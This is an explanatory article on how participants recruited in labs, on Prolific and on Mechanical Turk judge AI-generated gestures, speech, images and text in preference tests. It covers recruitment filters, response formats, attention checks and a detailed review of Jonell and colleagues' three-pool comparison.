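# In-lab, Prolific and Mechanical Turk participants in human preference tests of AI-generated outputs

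## What are the three participant pools, and how do people judge AI outputs?

In a human preference test, people see or hear two outputs, often from two versions of a generative model, and choose the better one. Researchers run such tests on AI-generated speech, gestures, video, images and text. They have mostly recruited participants from three pools: local people who come to a laboratory, users of Prolific (a website that recruits people for research), and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), but many published results still depend on its workers' answers.

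A study's participant pool is the population from which it draws its participants. In *Can we trust online crowdworkers?*, Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020) gave the same preference test to people from all three pools, and one of its trials shows what participants in these studies do. The participant sees two videos side by side, in which the same virtual character speaks the same words but makes gestures generated by different versions of a neural network. One version used both the audio and the text of the speech, and the other used only the audio. The participant can replay each video as often as they like, then answers the question "In which video are the character's movements most human-like?" by choosing the left video, the right video, or no difference. Each participant judged 21 pairs after five practice trials.

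A human preference test is a perceptual study, meaning its questions have no objectively correct answers. This makes careless participants hard to spot, because someone who clicks at random can give the same answers as someone with unusual taste.

### Why researchers still ask people

Software can score gesture videos without human participants, but its scores often fail to match people's judgments. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (Milkin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 automatic metrics with ratings from 101 people. The participants rated ten-second clips on five qualities, including human-likeness and how well the gestures fitted the content of the speech. No single metric tracked all five. Beat consistency, which measures how closely the accents of the movement coincide with those of the speech, correlated negatively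 with the human ratings of all five qualities.

Using a newer AI model for part of the job helped only somewhat. Milkin and colleagues built a metric that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the gestures in each clip. Its rank correlation with people's ratings of content and timing was 0.39, where 1 would mean that the metric and the people ranked the clips identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. Weighted combinations of 13 metrics did better, at 0.54 to 0.78 depending on the quality being rated. Milkin and colleagues treat even these as proxies for human judgment, not substitutes. Their figures come from 15 stretches of speech and four gesture models, so another set of models could well produce different correlations.

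Automatic metrics can also misjudge text and speech. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) explain in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that most metrics for generated text measure how closely an output resembles a human-written reference. A good answer in different words can therefore score badly. For speech, developers have trained programs on past listeners' ratings to predict how a new voice would score. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* that these programs may fail on languages or types of speech missing from their training data, and that a predicted score is not a real listener's opinion. They want papers on synthetic speech to include human listeners unless there is a good reason not to, since people will usually be the ones using the product.

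Human judgments are still an imperfect standard. Gehrmann and colleagues found that human evaluations of generated text vary a lot and rarely replicate, partly because papers document them poorly. Researchers who rely on human judgments therefore need to consider which participants they recruit.

### The three pools

In-lab participants live or study near a research group and take the test in its rooms. Jonell and colleagues recruited theirs in Stockholm through Facebook posts. Each participant used the same laptop in the same room, wearing headphones, with a researcher present. Some universities instead keep a standing list of people willing to take part. COBE Lab, at Aarhus University in Denmark, has a convenient but rather narrow pool of 5,768 active participants, of whom about 62% are aged 18 to 24 and 70% are students.

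Two graduate students, Ekaterina Damer and Phelim Bradley, launched Prolific in April 2014. They were frustrated with the available sources of participants and built the site as an alternative to Mechanical Turk for researchers, according to *Oxford startup Prolific takes on Amazon* (2017), a press release from Oxford University Innovation, the incubator that supported the company. People join Prolific specifically to take part in studies. They must be over 18 and verify an account, and Prolific accepts them from most OECD countries. Researchers can prescreen participants, which means limiting a study to members whose stored profile or record meets set criteria. Researchers see participants' ID codes but not their names.

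Amazon built Mechanical Turk as an internal system for distributing jobs that were easy for people but hard to automate, and opened it to other businesses in 2005, according to IEEE Spectrum. Researchers began using it later. Work was divided into Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs. Each was a self-contained job, such as transcribing a recording, identifying the objects in a photo or, in later research, completing a preference test. Under the rules in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, the customer who posted a HIT, called the requester, decided whether to approve the work and pay for it or to reject it. Researchers came to use a worker's approval rate, the share of past submissions that requesters had accepted, as a rough sign of quality.

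### What participants answer, and what the answers yield

Researchers collect judgments in several formats, and the same opinions can look quite different in each. Suppose five listeners hear two synthetic voices, A and B, read the same sentence. The answers in this table are invented.

| Listener | Preference | Single ratings, 1 to 5 (A / B) | A compared with B, -3 to +3 | MUSHRA, 0 to 100 (A / B) | MUSHRA (hidden original / poor version) |
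|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 / 4 | +1 | 72 / 66 | 98 / 20 |
| 2 | A | 5 / 4 | +2 | 80 / 61 | 100 / 25 |
| 3 | Tie | 4 / 4 | 0 | 70 / 70 | 95 / 15 |
| 4 | A | 4 / 3 | +1 | 74 / 63 | 100 / 30 |
| 5 | B | 3 / 4 | -1 | 64 / 70 | 97 / 20 |
| Result | A 3, B 1, tie 1 | 4.0 / 3.8 | +0.6 | 72 / 66 | 98 / 22 |

In the preference test, A gets 60% of the votes, B gets 20% and the other 20% are ties. *Motion-Omni* (2026), which presents a model that generates speech and body movement together, used this format. Four people judged 100 pairs of videos, and the majority decided each pair. Other researchers forbid ties, as in *RoboGesture* (2026), a paper on gestures for humanoid robots. Listener 3 would then have to pick a voice, and the result would become four to one or three to two, depending on a choice that may be random. Forcing a choice reveals slight preferences, but it also records a preference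 for people who have none. With or without ties, the votes show how many people prefer A, not how strongly they prefer it. The number of pairs also grows quickly as methods are added. *RoboGesture* compared five methods on 20 audio clips, which required 200 comparisons for each benchmark, and gave each participant 40 of them to limit fatigue.

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of ratings that people give to single items, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). *GestureFAR* (2026), another gesture model, had 20 participants rate videos this way for realness, synchrony with the speech, and smoothness. This format is simple but coarse. In the table, listener 1 prefers voice A but gives both voices a 4. Cooper and colleagues note that comparing pairs can reveal finer differences than MOS does. They also insist that comparing MOS results from different tests means little because ratings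 depend on context, so a developer who wants to show that their voice is better than a rival's has to include both in the same test.

In a comparison rating (CCR), people hear or see two items and rate one relative to the other, from much worse (-3) through about the same (0) to much better (+3). The average rating is the comparison MOS (CMOS), here +0.6 in favour of A. Like a preference vote, this format compares two items directly, but it also measures how strong the preference is. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (Naderi and Cutler, 2025) describes it as typically more sensitive than single ratings.

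MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) is a listening test in which people rate several versions of a sound side by side from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and a deliberately poor version, called the anchor. A listener who rates the hidden original as low as 40 probably wasn't paying attention, and the anchor sets the low end of the scale. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) explains that engineers developed the method for codecs, the programs that compress sound. Cooper and colleagues argue that there is no true MUSHRA test for synthetic speech because it has no anchors, so scores from MUSHRA-style tests of it are as relative as mean opinion scores (MOS).

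A comes out ahead in all four formats, but the same listeners' opinions look like a clear win for A when reported as three votes to one, and like almost no difference when reported as 4.0 against 3.8. A comparison of two pools therefore means little unless both answered in the same format.

### Checking attention and measuring agreement

An attention check is a trial with a known right answer, hidden among the real ones. Jonell and colleagues used two kinds. In one, a line of text or a synthetic voice inside the video told participants to report the video as broken, so anyone who was watching and listening could pass. In the other, the two videos were identical and the right answer was that there was no difference. This check is harder because a participant can pay full attention and still think they see a difference. Video researchers often use "gold" questions, such as a clean clip next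 to a visibly damaged copy.

Workers can pass an attention check without paying attention. Naderi and Cutler retested 26 Mechanical Turk workers whose earlier answers had looked suspicious. Fifteen of them passed the gold questions when the damaged clip was the smaller file, but failed once the researchers changed the file sizes so that it no longer was. They had apparently been judging by file size instead of picture quality.

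For the real trials, which have no right answer, researchers look at agreement. Inter-rater agreement is how far different people give the same item the same rating. Intra-rater agreement is how far one person is consistent with themselves, for example when the same pair comes up twice. A common measure of both is the intraclass correlation (ICC). In one standard form it is a share of variance:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

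Suppose the ratings of many clips have a total variance of 1.0. Real differences between the clips account for 0.6, differences in how generous raters are for 0.1, and everything else (mood, slips, personal taste) for 0.3. The ICC is then 0.6. It approaches 1 when ratings depend almost entirely on the clip, and 0 when they depend almost entirely on the rater and chance.

A low ICC can result from careless raters, clips of nearly equal quality, or attentive raters with different preferences. High agreement can also be misleading, because listeners may all favour a clip for being louder. Cooper and colleagues point out that volume affects how natural a voice sounds.

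### Pool and setting

Moving a study from the lab to Prolific changes both the participant pool and the setting, because Prolific participants take the test unsupervised on their own devices. If the results differ, the researcher can't tell from that comparison alone whether the pool or the setting is responsible. Comparing Prolific with Mechanical Turk comes closer to isolating the effect of the pool, since people on both sites work unsupervised. To isolate the effect of the setting, a researcher could have half of one pool take the test in the lab and the other half at home.

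A participant's setting can affect their judgments even when they do everything right. Some online workers do the task through a remote desktop, meaning that they control a second computer over the internet and watch its screen on their own. The connection compresses the video again, so they effectively judge a different video from the one other participants see. Naderi and Cutler found that people with such connections missed severe freezes in the picture that other participants noticed.

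Researchers can bring some of the lab's control into an online study. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) recruited people on Prolific, required a desktop computer, disabled the playback controls, and accepted a rating only after at least 85% of the clip had played. These measures make the setting more like a lab, though researchers still can't check whether participants were distracted by something else in the room.

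### Three ways in which pools can differ

Suppose 70% of in-lab participants prefer voice A to voice B. Another pool could differ in the direction of the preference, with only 40% choosing A, or in its size, with 60% choosing A. It could also differ in noise, meaning that its answers vary more around the same underlying preference.

Random answers can make a preference look weaker than it is. If a fifth of the participants in the second pool click at random and the rest share the lab's 70% preference for A, the expected vote for A is 66% (four fifths of 70%, plus half of the remaining fifth). If half of them click at random, it is 60%. Random clicking pulls the result towards an even split but can't, on average, reverse it. A real reversal requires a systematic difference, such as different tastes or equipment that spoils one voice more than the other. Recruiting more people doesn't correct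 for random clicking. With a fifth clicking at random, increasing the sample from 100 to 400 independent answers reduces the margin of error from about nine percentage points to about four and a half, but the expected vote is still 66%.

A developer who only wants to know which of two models to release can tolerate a fair amount of inattention, given enough participants, but a researcher who reports how much better one model is cannot. Noise also makes it easy to conclude wrongly that two pools agree, since a small or noisy comparison may find no significant difference even where one exists. Cooper and colleagues give the same warning about papers that declare two voices equivalent because a test found no significant difference between them.

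## How does each pool recruit, and how far can a researcher control who takes part?

### Local adverts and student pools

A laboratory mostly recruits people who live nearby and see the invitation. Labs that need older participants usually find them through personal contacts, newsletters and doctors' offices, as Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*.

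Student pools are easier to fill. Psychology departments commonly give students course credit for taking part in studies. In the pool described in DePaul University's *Prescreening Survey*, students on the introductory psychology course answer a demographic survey at the start of each quarter, and researchers can add their own screening questions once an ethics board has approved the exact wording. A researcher planning a listening test could use this to ask about hearing problems. Some booking software also lets researchers set the proportions of different participants they want, as Sona Systems' *Balanced Responses* explains. A researcher can therefore ask for equal numbers of men and women, but cannot recruit many fifty-year-olds from a first-year psychology class.

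### Prolific

People who want to join Prolific go on a waitlist, and the company invites some of them according to demand. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* reports that the company invites 13% of applicants and that 55% of those invited pass the entry checks, so roughly 7 in 100 applicants get in. The checks include a survey that screens for low-effort answers and misuse of AI.

Members then fill in a profile, which researchers can filter on using several hundred filters, including first language, student status and handedness. Prolific requires members to answer only the questions about age and country of residence, so any other filter also excludes people who left that question blank. Members can't see which filters a study uses. They also can't quickly change an answer to qualify, because after deleting one they have to wait until their current studies finish before entering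 another. Researchers can run a screening survey for a trait with no built-in filter.

If a researcher sets no filters, any member can take part and places go to whoever claims them first, so the sample depends on who is active. According to Prolific's *We recently went viral on TikTok*, a TikTok video in July 2021 brought the site about 30,000 new members, mostly women in their twenties, and study participants soon skewed younger and more female.

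Prolific's quotas let a researcher choose participants' characteristics and the share of places for each group, such as 30% from Spain and 70% from France. If Prolific reopens a place because someone dropped out or the researcher rejected their work, only a person with the same characteristics can take it. According to Prolific's *How do I balance my sample within demographics?*, a study can have up to 75 groups, and the researcher can't change the quotas after publishing it.

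Prolific also offers representative samples, but only for the UK and the US and only for 300 or more participants. The standard version divides the population by age (five brackets), sex (two groups) and ethnicity (five groups), which makes 50 subgroups. Each subgroup gets one place, and Prolific distributes the rest in proportion to census figures. If some places are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can drop the age brackets for those places. Prolific gives an example in which 1,000 participants have three requirements each. The sample meets 2,880 of the 3,000 requirements, so Prolific reports an "accuracy" of 96%, even though 100 of the participants don't fit the subgroup whose place they took.

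Representative samples have two other drawbacks for preference tests. The oldest bracket is 55 and over, so a sample can fill its quota with people in their late fifties and contain almost nobody over 75. Researchers also can't combine a representative sample with other filters, except to exclude particular people or those who took part in their earlier studies. They can still screen people inside the study, for example by checking for working headphones, but the results then represent only those who pass.

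### Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk's standard filters, called qualifications, mostly concerned a worker's record on the site. By default, any active worker could accept a task (HIT), but the requester could restrict it by number of approved HITs, approval rate, country or US state, or Master status, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Selecting eligible workers*.

Researchers could easily misuse the approval rate. Because a single rejection would badly damage a newcomer's rate, the site gave everyone with fewer than 100 submitted assignments a rate of 100%, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *QualificationRequirement*. A study that required 95% approval therefore admitted beginners unless it also required more than 100 approved HITs. Cohen and colleagues point out that a careless worker could also keep a high rate over many assignments, because academics usually have to pay everyone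 who finishes a study, however poor the answers.

Amazon gave Master status to the workers its statistical models scored highest on approval, time on the site and variety of work. Workers couldn't apply for it, and requesters paid extra to use it. Requesters could also write their own qualification test with an answer key, or pay for "premium" qualifications based on optional profile questions.

Researchers had only coarse control over demographics on Mechanical Turk. When Cohen and colleagues wanted an even spread of ages in 2021, they could request only three age brackets there (18–35, 35–55 and over 55), but could set seven on Prolific. Rare groups were even harder to recruit. Naderi, Mittag and colleagues (2020), who compared native and non-native listeners in *Effect of Language Proficiency on Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms*, tried several times to find German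 speakers on Mechanical Turk and failed, so they recruited them through another platform, Clickworker.

### What each pool checks

| | In-lab | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Researcher meets the person | Government ID matched to a live video selfie, with surprise re-checks | Tax details and an automated identity check at sign-up |
| Age | Participant's word, unless the lab asks for proof | Verified | Worker's word |
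| Location | Participant is in the room | Country of residence verified | Mailing address the worker entered |
| Language | Researcher can talk with the person | Participant's word | No standard qualification |
| Hearing | Only if the researcher tests it | Only if the researcher tests it | Only if the researcher tested it |

The controls in the last two rows matter most for tests of speech, and they are the weakest. Prolific warns that it doesn't guarantee fluency in English by default, so a researcher who needs fluent listeners has to add a language filter, which relies on what members report about themselves. On Mechanical Turk, a requester could restrict a HIT to the US in the hope of selecting English speakers, but a worker with a false address would still qualify.

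Naderi and colleagues addressed some of the gaps by building tests into the listening task itself to check participants' hearing, whether the room was quiet enough and whether they were using headphones. The researchers recruited native speakers but gave them no formal language test.

### Who actually took part

In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same survey to US participants from several sources, including Prolific, Mechanical Turk and their university's student pool. On Prolific and Mechanical Turk, they admitted only people with at least 100 completed surveys and an approval rate of 95% or more.

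| | Student pool | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 555 | 496 | 500 |
| Mean age (standard deviation) | 18.5 (1.3) | 37.2 (14.0) | 38.8 (11.5) |
| Women | 62% | 68% | 36% |
| White | 68% | 72% | 75% |
| Asian | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| Black | 4% | 10% | 15% |
| Bachelor's degree as highest qualification | 2% | 36% | 60% |
| Family income above $150,000 | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| "Strong" Democrats | 20% | 35% | 46% |
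| "Strong" Republicans | 5% | 7% | 22% |

The students differed from the other two groups mainly in age and family income. The students answered online, so the table describes people a lab might recruit, not participants in a lab study. Participants from the two websites had similar average ages, but the proportions of women and graduates were very different. About 8% of the students skipped the demographic questions, which slightly lowers most of their percentages.

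These figures describe one set of samples and can vary in others. In the samples that Cohen and colleagues collected in 2021, also from the US, the order was reversed, with women making up 58% of the Mechanical Turk participants and 53% of those on Prolific. The two teams used different filters, and the later one also set age quotas. A researcher who wants to know the make-up of a sample has to measure it, because little can be inferred from the platform alone.

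### Age differences across six platforms

Cohen and colleagues tested whether online samples reproduce known differences between younger and older people. Their final sample contained 1,758 US residents from six platforms. Besides Mechanical Turk and Prolific, they used CloudResearch's MTurk Toolkit, which selected better workers from Mechanical Turk, and three survey panels (Lucid, Prime Panels and Qualtrics Panels), which invite people from existing lists. They aimed for 210 participants per platform, spread evenly across adult ages. Everyone used a desktop or laptop, passed three simple attention checks, and completed a personality questionnaire, four cognitive tests and some questions about politics.

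The sites where people choose studies for themselves supplied very few participants aged 80 or over. Mechanical Turk supplied none, Prolific one and the Toolkit two, while each panel supplied between 28 and 35. Mechanical Turk also had the smallest sample, at 175, because the researchers excluded many of its participants for poor data.

Most of the expected age differences appeared on all six platforms. Older people had larger vocabularies, matched symbols to digits more slowly, and described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic. Some cognitive results differed on Mechanical Turk. With education held constant, scores on the symbol test fell by 0.31 items per year of age there and by 0.48 on Prolific, or about 12 and 19 items over 40 years. Mechanical Turk was also the only platform where older people were reliably more accurate than younger ones on a test of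 sustained attention. Cohen and colleagues think that unusually poor performance by its younger workers explains at least part of this.

If they are right, the result of comparing Mechanical Turk with Prolific could depend on the participants' ages. At age 48, the reference point in the analysis, Prolific participants had better vocabulary but did not differ significantly on the other cognitive measures. The gap may well be wider among people in their twenties. The study had no in-lab group. Its cognitive tests also have right answers, so it can't show whether the two groups would prefer different AI outputs.

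### Do demographics change judgements of AI outputs?

Participants' age seems to matter when they compare chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, an evaluation in which 23,404 Prolific members from the UK and US compared 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models side by side. After at least three turns, they picked the better model or declared a tie.

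The researchers then ranked the models within each demographic group and measured how far each model's rank differed from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by political affiliation and 1.3 by ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. Older participants also declared more ties (12.5%) than the youngest group (9.7%).

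These numbers call for caution because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny difference in votes could move one several places. Participants also chose their own topics. If older people asked about different things and got better or worse answers as a result, the age gap would partly reflect the conversations rather than the participants' tastes. All three authors work at Prolific, which sells access to participants by demographic group. Some groups are also small. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses a later version of the HUMAINE data, counts 14,266 votes for one ethnic group and only 1,392 for another, even after narrowing the comparison to 15 models.

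Other studies found smaller demographic effects or none. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people slightly preferred responses that sounded less human, across several datasets. In PRISM, a dataset that links ratings of chatbots to information about the raters, this preference did not vary significantly with race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. This is compatible with HUMAINE, since tone is only one of the things that make people prefer a response. It suggests that demographic groups can differ in overall preference without differing on every quality a researcher might ask about.

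For images, the evidence is more about harm than preference. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that raters' age and ethnicity had statistically significant but small effects on how harmful they found AI-generated pictures. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.53, just above chance. An effect this small would hardly matter in a comparison of two image generators, but it could matter in a study of which pictures to block.

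Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret, because the people recruited in each country often differ in other ways. *CulturalFrames* (2025) had people in ten countries rate AI-generated images. Its raters were 78% male in Chile and 32% male in China, and their average age was 31 in Chile and 44 in Japan. If raters in two of these countries disagree about an image, the cause could be culture, age or sex.

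Language has a clearer effect, at least on judgements of speech. In the 2020 study, Naderi and colleagues degraded English, German and Mandarin recordings in 11 ways with car noise, distortion or both, and kept a clean version for comparison. English speakers on Mechanical Turk and German speakers on Clickworker rated the speech, the background noise and the overall quality.

Average ratings of the different versions correlated at 0.97 or higher across languages, so native and non-native listeners largely agreed on what sounded good and bad. Native listeners usually rated the speech itself higher, and sometimes the overall quality, but language made no difference to ratings of the noise. Language could still change conclusions about which versions differed. The researchers tested whether German listeners' speech ratings differed significantly for each of the 66 possible pairs of the 12 versions.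 The results for English recordings differed from those for German recordings in 8 pairs (12%), and the results for Mandarin recordings differed from the German ones in 5 (8%).

The German half of the experiment is more convincing because the same people rated all three languages. When the researchers compared the two groups of listeners, they couldn't fully separate the effect of native language from that of the platform, because the groups differed in both. The recordings were also of real people speaking through noise. Synthetic voices can have a different kind of fault, such as a wrongly stressed word, which a non-native listener might miss.

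### What matching achieves

Suppose 70% of people under 35 prefer voice A, but only 50% of older people do. Even if everyone answers carefully, a pool of students under 35 would show a 70% preference for A, while a Prolific sample split equally between the two age groups would show 60%. Limiting the Prolific sample to people under 35 would remove the difference. Researchers who compare pools therefore try to match them, as Jonell and colleagues did with their in-lab and Prolific participants.

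Researchers can also correct for age after collecting the answers. The method is called post-stratification, and HUMAINE used a version of it. The researcher multiplies each group's result by that group's share of the population and adds up the products:

estimate = (share under 35 × their preference) + (share 35 and over × their preference)

If 30% of the population is under 35, the estimate is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%. The correction reduces precision. Each older participant now counts as 1.4 people and each younger one as 0.6, so 100 weighted answers are about as informative as 86 unweighted ones. The correction also requires some answers from every group, so it can't recover the views of older people from a sample made up entirely of students.

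Matching removes only the differences that the researcher measured. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compares a Prolific sample from 2024 with a national US sample. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but it was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. Experience with AI could easily affect a preference test, since people who use chatbots every day may notice stock phrases that others don't. Pew Research Center found a similar problem in ordinary surveys. Across ten samples, a closer demographic match to the population did not strongly predict more accurate answers.

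Participants of the same age, sex and country can also differ in how many studies they have taken part in. Douglas and colleagues required Prolific and Mechanical Turk participants to have completed at least 100 earlier surveys, whereas a first-year student may never have taken part in a study. Experienced participants may recognise an attention check immediately, or have settled habits about when to choose "no difference". Students in a credit pool take part to meet a course requirement, while online participants work for money and can lose access to future studies if researchers reject their answers.

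Equipment is easier to deal with because the researcher can test it directly. Naderi and colleagues discarded 13% of submissions from Mechanical Turk and 25% from Clickworker because they failed hearing, headphone, room or attention tests or showed suspicious rating patterns. The same tests would work on Prolific and in a lab, where they would also identify participants with poor hearing whom the researcher might otherwise assume to be reliable.

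## Did the same preference test give the same answer in all three pools?

Before collecting any data, Jonell and colleagues predicted that lab participants would prefer different gestures than online participants, pass more attention checks, and agree more closely with one another. The results supported none of these predictions. But with only 24 people in each pool, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference in preference, and could well have missed a gap of ten percentage points between two pools.

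### Two versions of one gesture model

The videos in the test came from Gesticulator, a neural network that turns speech into upper-body movement for a virtual character. Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues (2020) trained it on 244 minutes of recordings of one male actor talking freely. The sound of the speech helps the network time beat gestures, the small movements that stress a word, and a transcript helps it produce gestures that carry meaning, such as raising a hand on the word "high".

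To find out which components mattered, Kucherenko and colleagues built six more versions, each with one component removed. Jonell and colleagues used two of these in their comparison. "No text" received only the sound. "No PCA" received both the sound and the transcript but lacked principal component analysis, a compression step that reduced each pose from 45 numbers to 12 and made the movement less varied. "No text" kept this step, so the two versions differed in both input and compression.

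In the original study, Mechanical Turk participants compared each version only with the complete model. They judged the complete model clearly more human-like than "No text" but had no significant preference between it and "No PCA". "No PCA" was therefore likely to win a direct comparison, probably by a wide margin. That makes it fairly easy for the three pools to agree, because people with different tastes or poor equipment can still see a large difference in quality.

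Jonell and colleagues report that preferences in all three pools were consistent with the earlier results. They chart each pool's vote shares but give no percentages in the text, so the exact comparison between pools comes from their statistical tests.

### How the test worked

Of the 21 trials that followed the practice, 15 were real comparisons. The software drew them at random from 28 stretches of speech, each about ten seconds long, and randomised which version appeared on the left. The other six were the attention checks. Four of these had an instruction to report the video, two written and two spoken. Jonell and colleagues spread those four across the whole test and put the two pairs of identical videos at trials 10 and 16. They used the same 24 fixed trial orders in each pool, so the order of the videos can't explain differences between pools.

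They had also preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They later made a few changes. The main one was to measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead of Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how often two raters choose the same category. They also dropped a fourth hypothesis, which they say had become irrelevant. Neither change affects the main test of preference. They hid the pool names and the meaning of the preference scores from themselves until they had run every test.

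### Who took part

| | In-lab | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Mean age (standard deviation) | 28 (6) | 28 (6) | 41 (13) |
| Women / men / other | 10 / 13 / 1 | 10 / 13 / 1 | 12 / 11 / 1 |
| Degree or higher | 96% | 96% | 58% |
| Current students | 66% | 46% | 0% |
| Nationalities | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Experience with technology, 1 to 5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
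| Similar studies taken before (mean) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Jonell and colleagues used Prolific's filters to match the lab group's age, gender, education and employment status. They asked Prolific participants the filter questions again at the start and turned away anyone whose answers didn't fit their profile. The two groups matched very closely on everything except student status.

They couldn't do the same on Mechanical Turk. The workers there were on average 13 years older, and none were students. All were in the United States, had completed at least 10,000 HITs and had an approval rate of at least 98%. These requirements were stricter than many researchers set, so the results describe some of the site's most experienced workers.

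If the Mechanical Turk group had disagreed with the others, it would have been unclear whether age, education, country or the platform was responsible. Agreement is easier to interpret, because a strong effect of any one of these would be hidden only if other differences happened to cancel it out. The lab and Prolific groups match on most demographics but differ in both pool and setting, so comparing them can't separate the effects of those two factors.

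### Preferences and agreement

Jonell and colleagues excluded trials in which a participant reported a problem with the video. This left 358 of 360 judgements from the lab, 359 of 360 from Prolific and all 360 from Mechanical Turk.

They coded a vote for "No text" as -1, a tie as 0 and a vote for "No PCA" as +1, then fitted a cumulative link mixed model. The model treats the three answers as steps on a single scale and estimates whether answers shift up or down that scale between pools. It also allows for some participants leaning towards one version throughout, and for some pairs of videos favouring one version more than others do. Adding the pool to the model did not significantly improve its fit to the data (chi-squared(2) = 0.54, p = 0.77). If the pool had no effect, chance would still produce differences at least this large in about 77% of repeated experiments.

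This kind of test can overlook a difference in how often people declare a tie. Suppose one pool splits its votes 45% to 45% with 10% ties, and another splits them 30% to 30% with 40% ties. The second pool is much less willing to choose, but the balance between the two versions is the same, so the model would show no shift along the scale. This hardly matters to a developer who wants to know which version people prefer, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how many people can see any difference.

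Jonell and colleagues next calculated ICCs for agreement between participants and for each participant's self-consistency. The 95% confidence intervals for the three pools overlapped on both measures. They conclude that the pools were equally reliable. The evidence on self-consistency is rather indirect, because the researchers don't describe showing anyone the same real pair twice. The self-consistency figure presumably comes from how the statistical model divides up the variation in the answers.

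### Attention, time and comments

Of the 72 participants, 69 passed all four checks that told them to report a video as broken. The other three each failed one check. All three were in the lab with a researcher present, and all three missed a written instruction rather than a spoken one. This does not show that lab participants pay less attention, because three failures distributed at random across three equal groups would all land in the same group about 10% of the time.

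These checks are good evidence against random clicking, because someone clicking at random would be very unlikely to choose the report button at the right moment four times. They are weaker evidence against milder lapses, partly because the groups were small. Even with no failures among 24 workers, the true failure rate among similar workers could be as high as about 12%.

Many more people failed the checks with two identical videos. Of the 72 participants, 32 failed at least one, again with no significant difference between pools (chi-squared(2) = 0.17, p = 0.91). Someone choosing at random among the three answers would have an 11% chance of passing both checks, whereas 56% of the participants did. Many of those who failed had probably watched carefully, so excluding them all would have removed almost half of the sample, including people whose other answers were usable.

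Average time per trial did not differ significantly either (chi-squared(2) = 1.23, p = 0.54), although times varied more on Mechanical Turk. Averages can hide problems, because the times of one person who rushes and another who leaves the test open while doing something else may average out to a normal time.

The only clear difference was that lab participants wrote significantly longer optional comments at the end than participants on either website (chi-squared(2) = 800.99, p < 0.001). Comment length did not differ significantly between the two online groups. Jonell and colleagues suggest that lab participants may have put more effort and commitment into the task. Lab participants may also have written more out of politeness because the researcher was nearby, while online workers could use the time to start another paid task. Neither the attention checks nor the trial times point to greater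 effort in the lab, so comment length is weak evidence of the quality of the votes.

### The earlier Mechanical Turk study

The good behaviour of the Mechanical Turk workers is surprising given the study that Jonell and colleagues were replicating. In that study, Kucherenko and colleagues started with 600 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded 477 (79.5%) because they failed attention checks, had technical problems or stopped early. They made some changes for a second study, which compared "No PCA" with a rival model, but still excluded 43 of 70 people.

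| | Earlier study, first test | Earlier study, second test | Jonell and colleagues, Mechanical Turk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $3 | $5 | $9.40, including a $5.50 bonus |
| Pairs per person | 26 | 26 | 21 |
| Questions about each pair | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Main attention checks | Badly degraded sound or picture | The same, with clearer instructions | A message saying to report the video |
| Excluded | 477 of 600 | 43 of 70 | 0 of 24 |

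Jonell and colleagues point to two explanations. They paid the equivalent of $28.20 an hour, against about $9 in the first test, and their attention checks were explicit. The earlier checks degraded a video until it was unusable and relied on participants to report it. An attentive participant could easily misunderstand this in a test of computer-generated videos. They might assume the bad picture is something to judge, or decide they can still compare the movements and carry on. Kucherenko and colleagues evidently suspected some confusion, since they clarified the instructions for the second test.

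The table shows a third possible explanation, the amount of work. Participants in the first test answered four questions about each of 26 pairs, roughly five times as many questions as in the later experiment. The filters may also have differed, since Kucherenko and colleagues don't mention a minimum number of HITs or approval rate. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the pay, the checks, the shorter task or the choice of workers. The second test doesn't settle this either, because exclusions fell from 79.5% to 61% after the researchers raised the payment, rewrote the instructions and halved the number of questions together.

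High exclusion rates were common in this field, though rarely so extreme. Jonell and colleagues cite two other gesture studies that excluded 28% and 43% of their participants. An exclusion rate therefore depends on the test as well as the participants, and researchers comparing the rates of two platforms need to use the same checks on both.

### How large a difference could the experiment have missed?

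Jonell and colleagues' experiment did not detect a difference between the three pools, but this does not establish their stronger conclusion that the pools did not differ.

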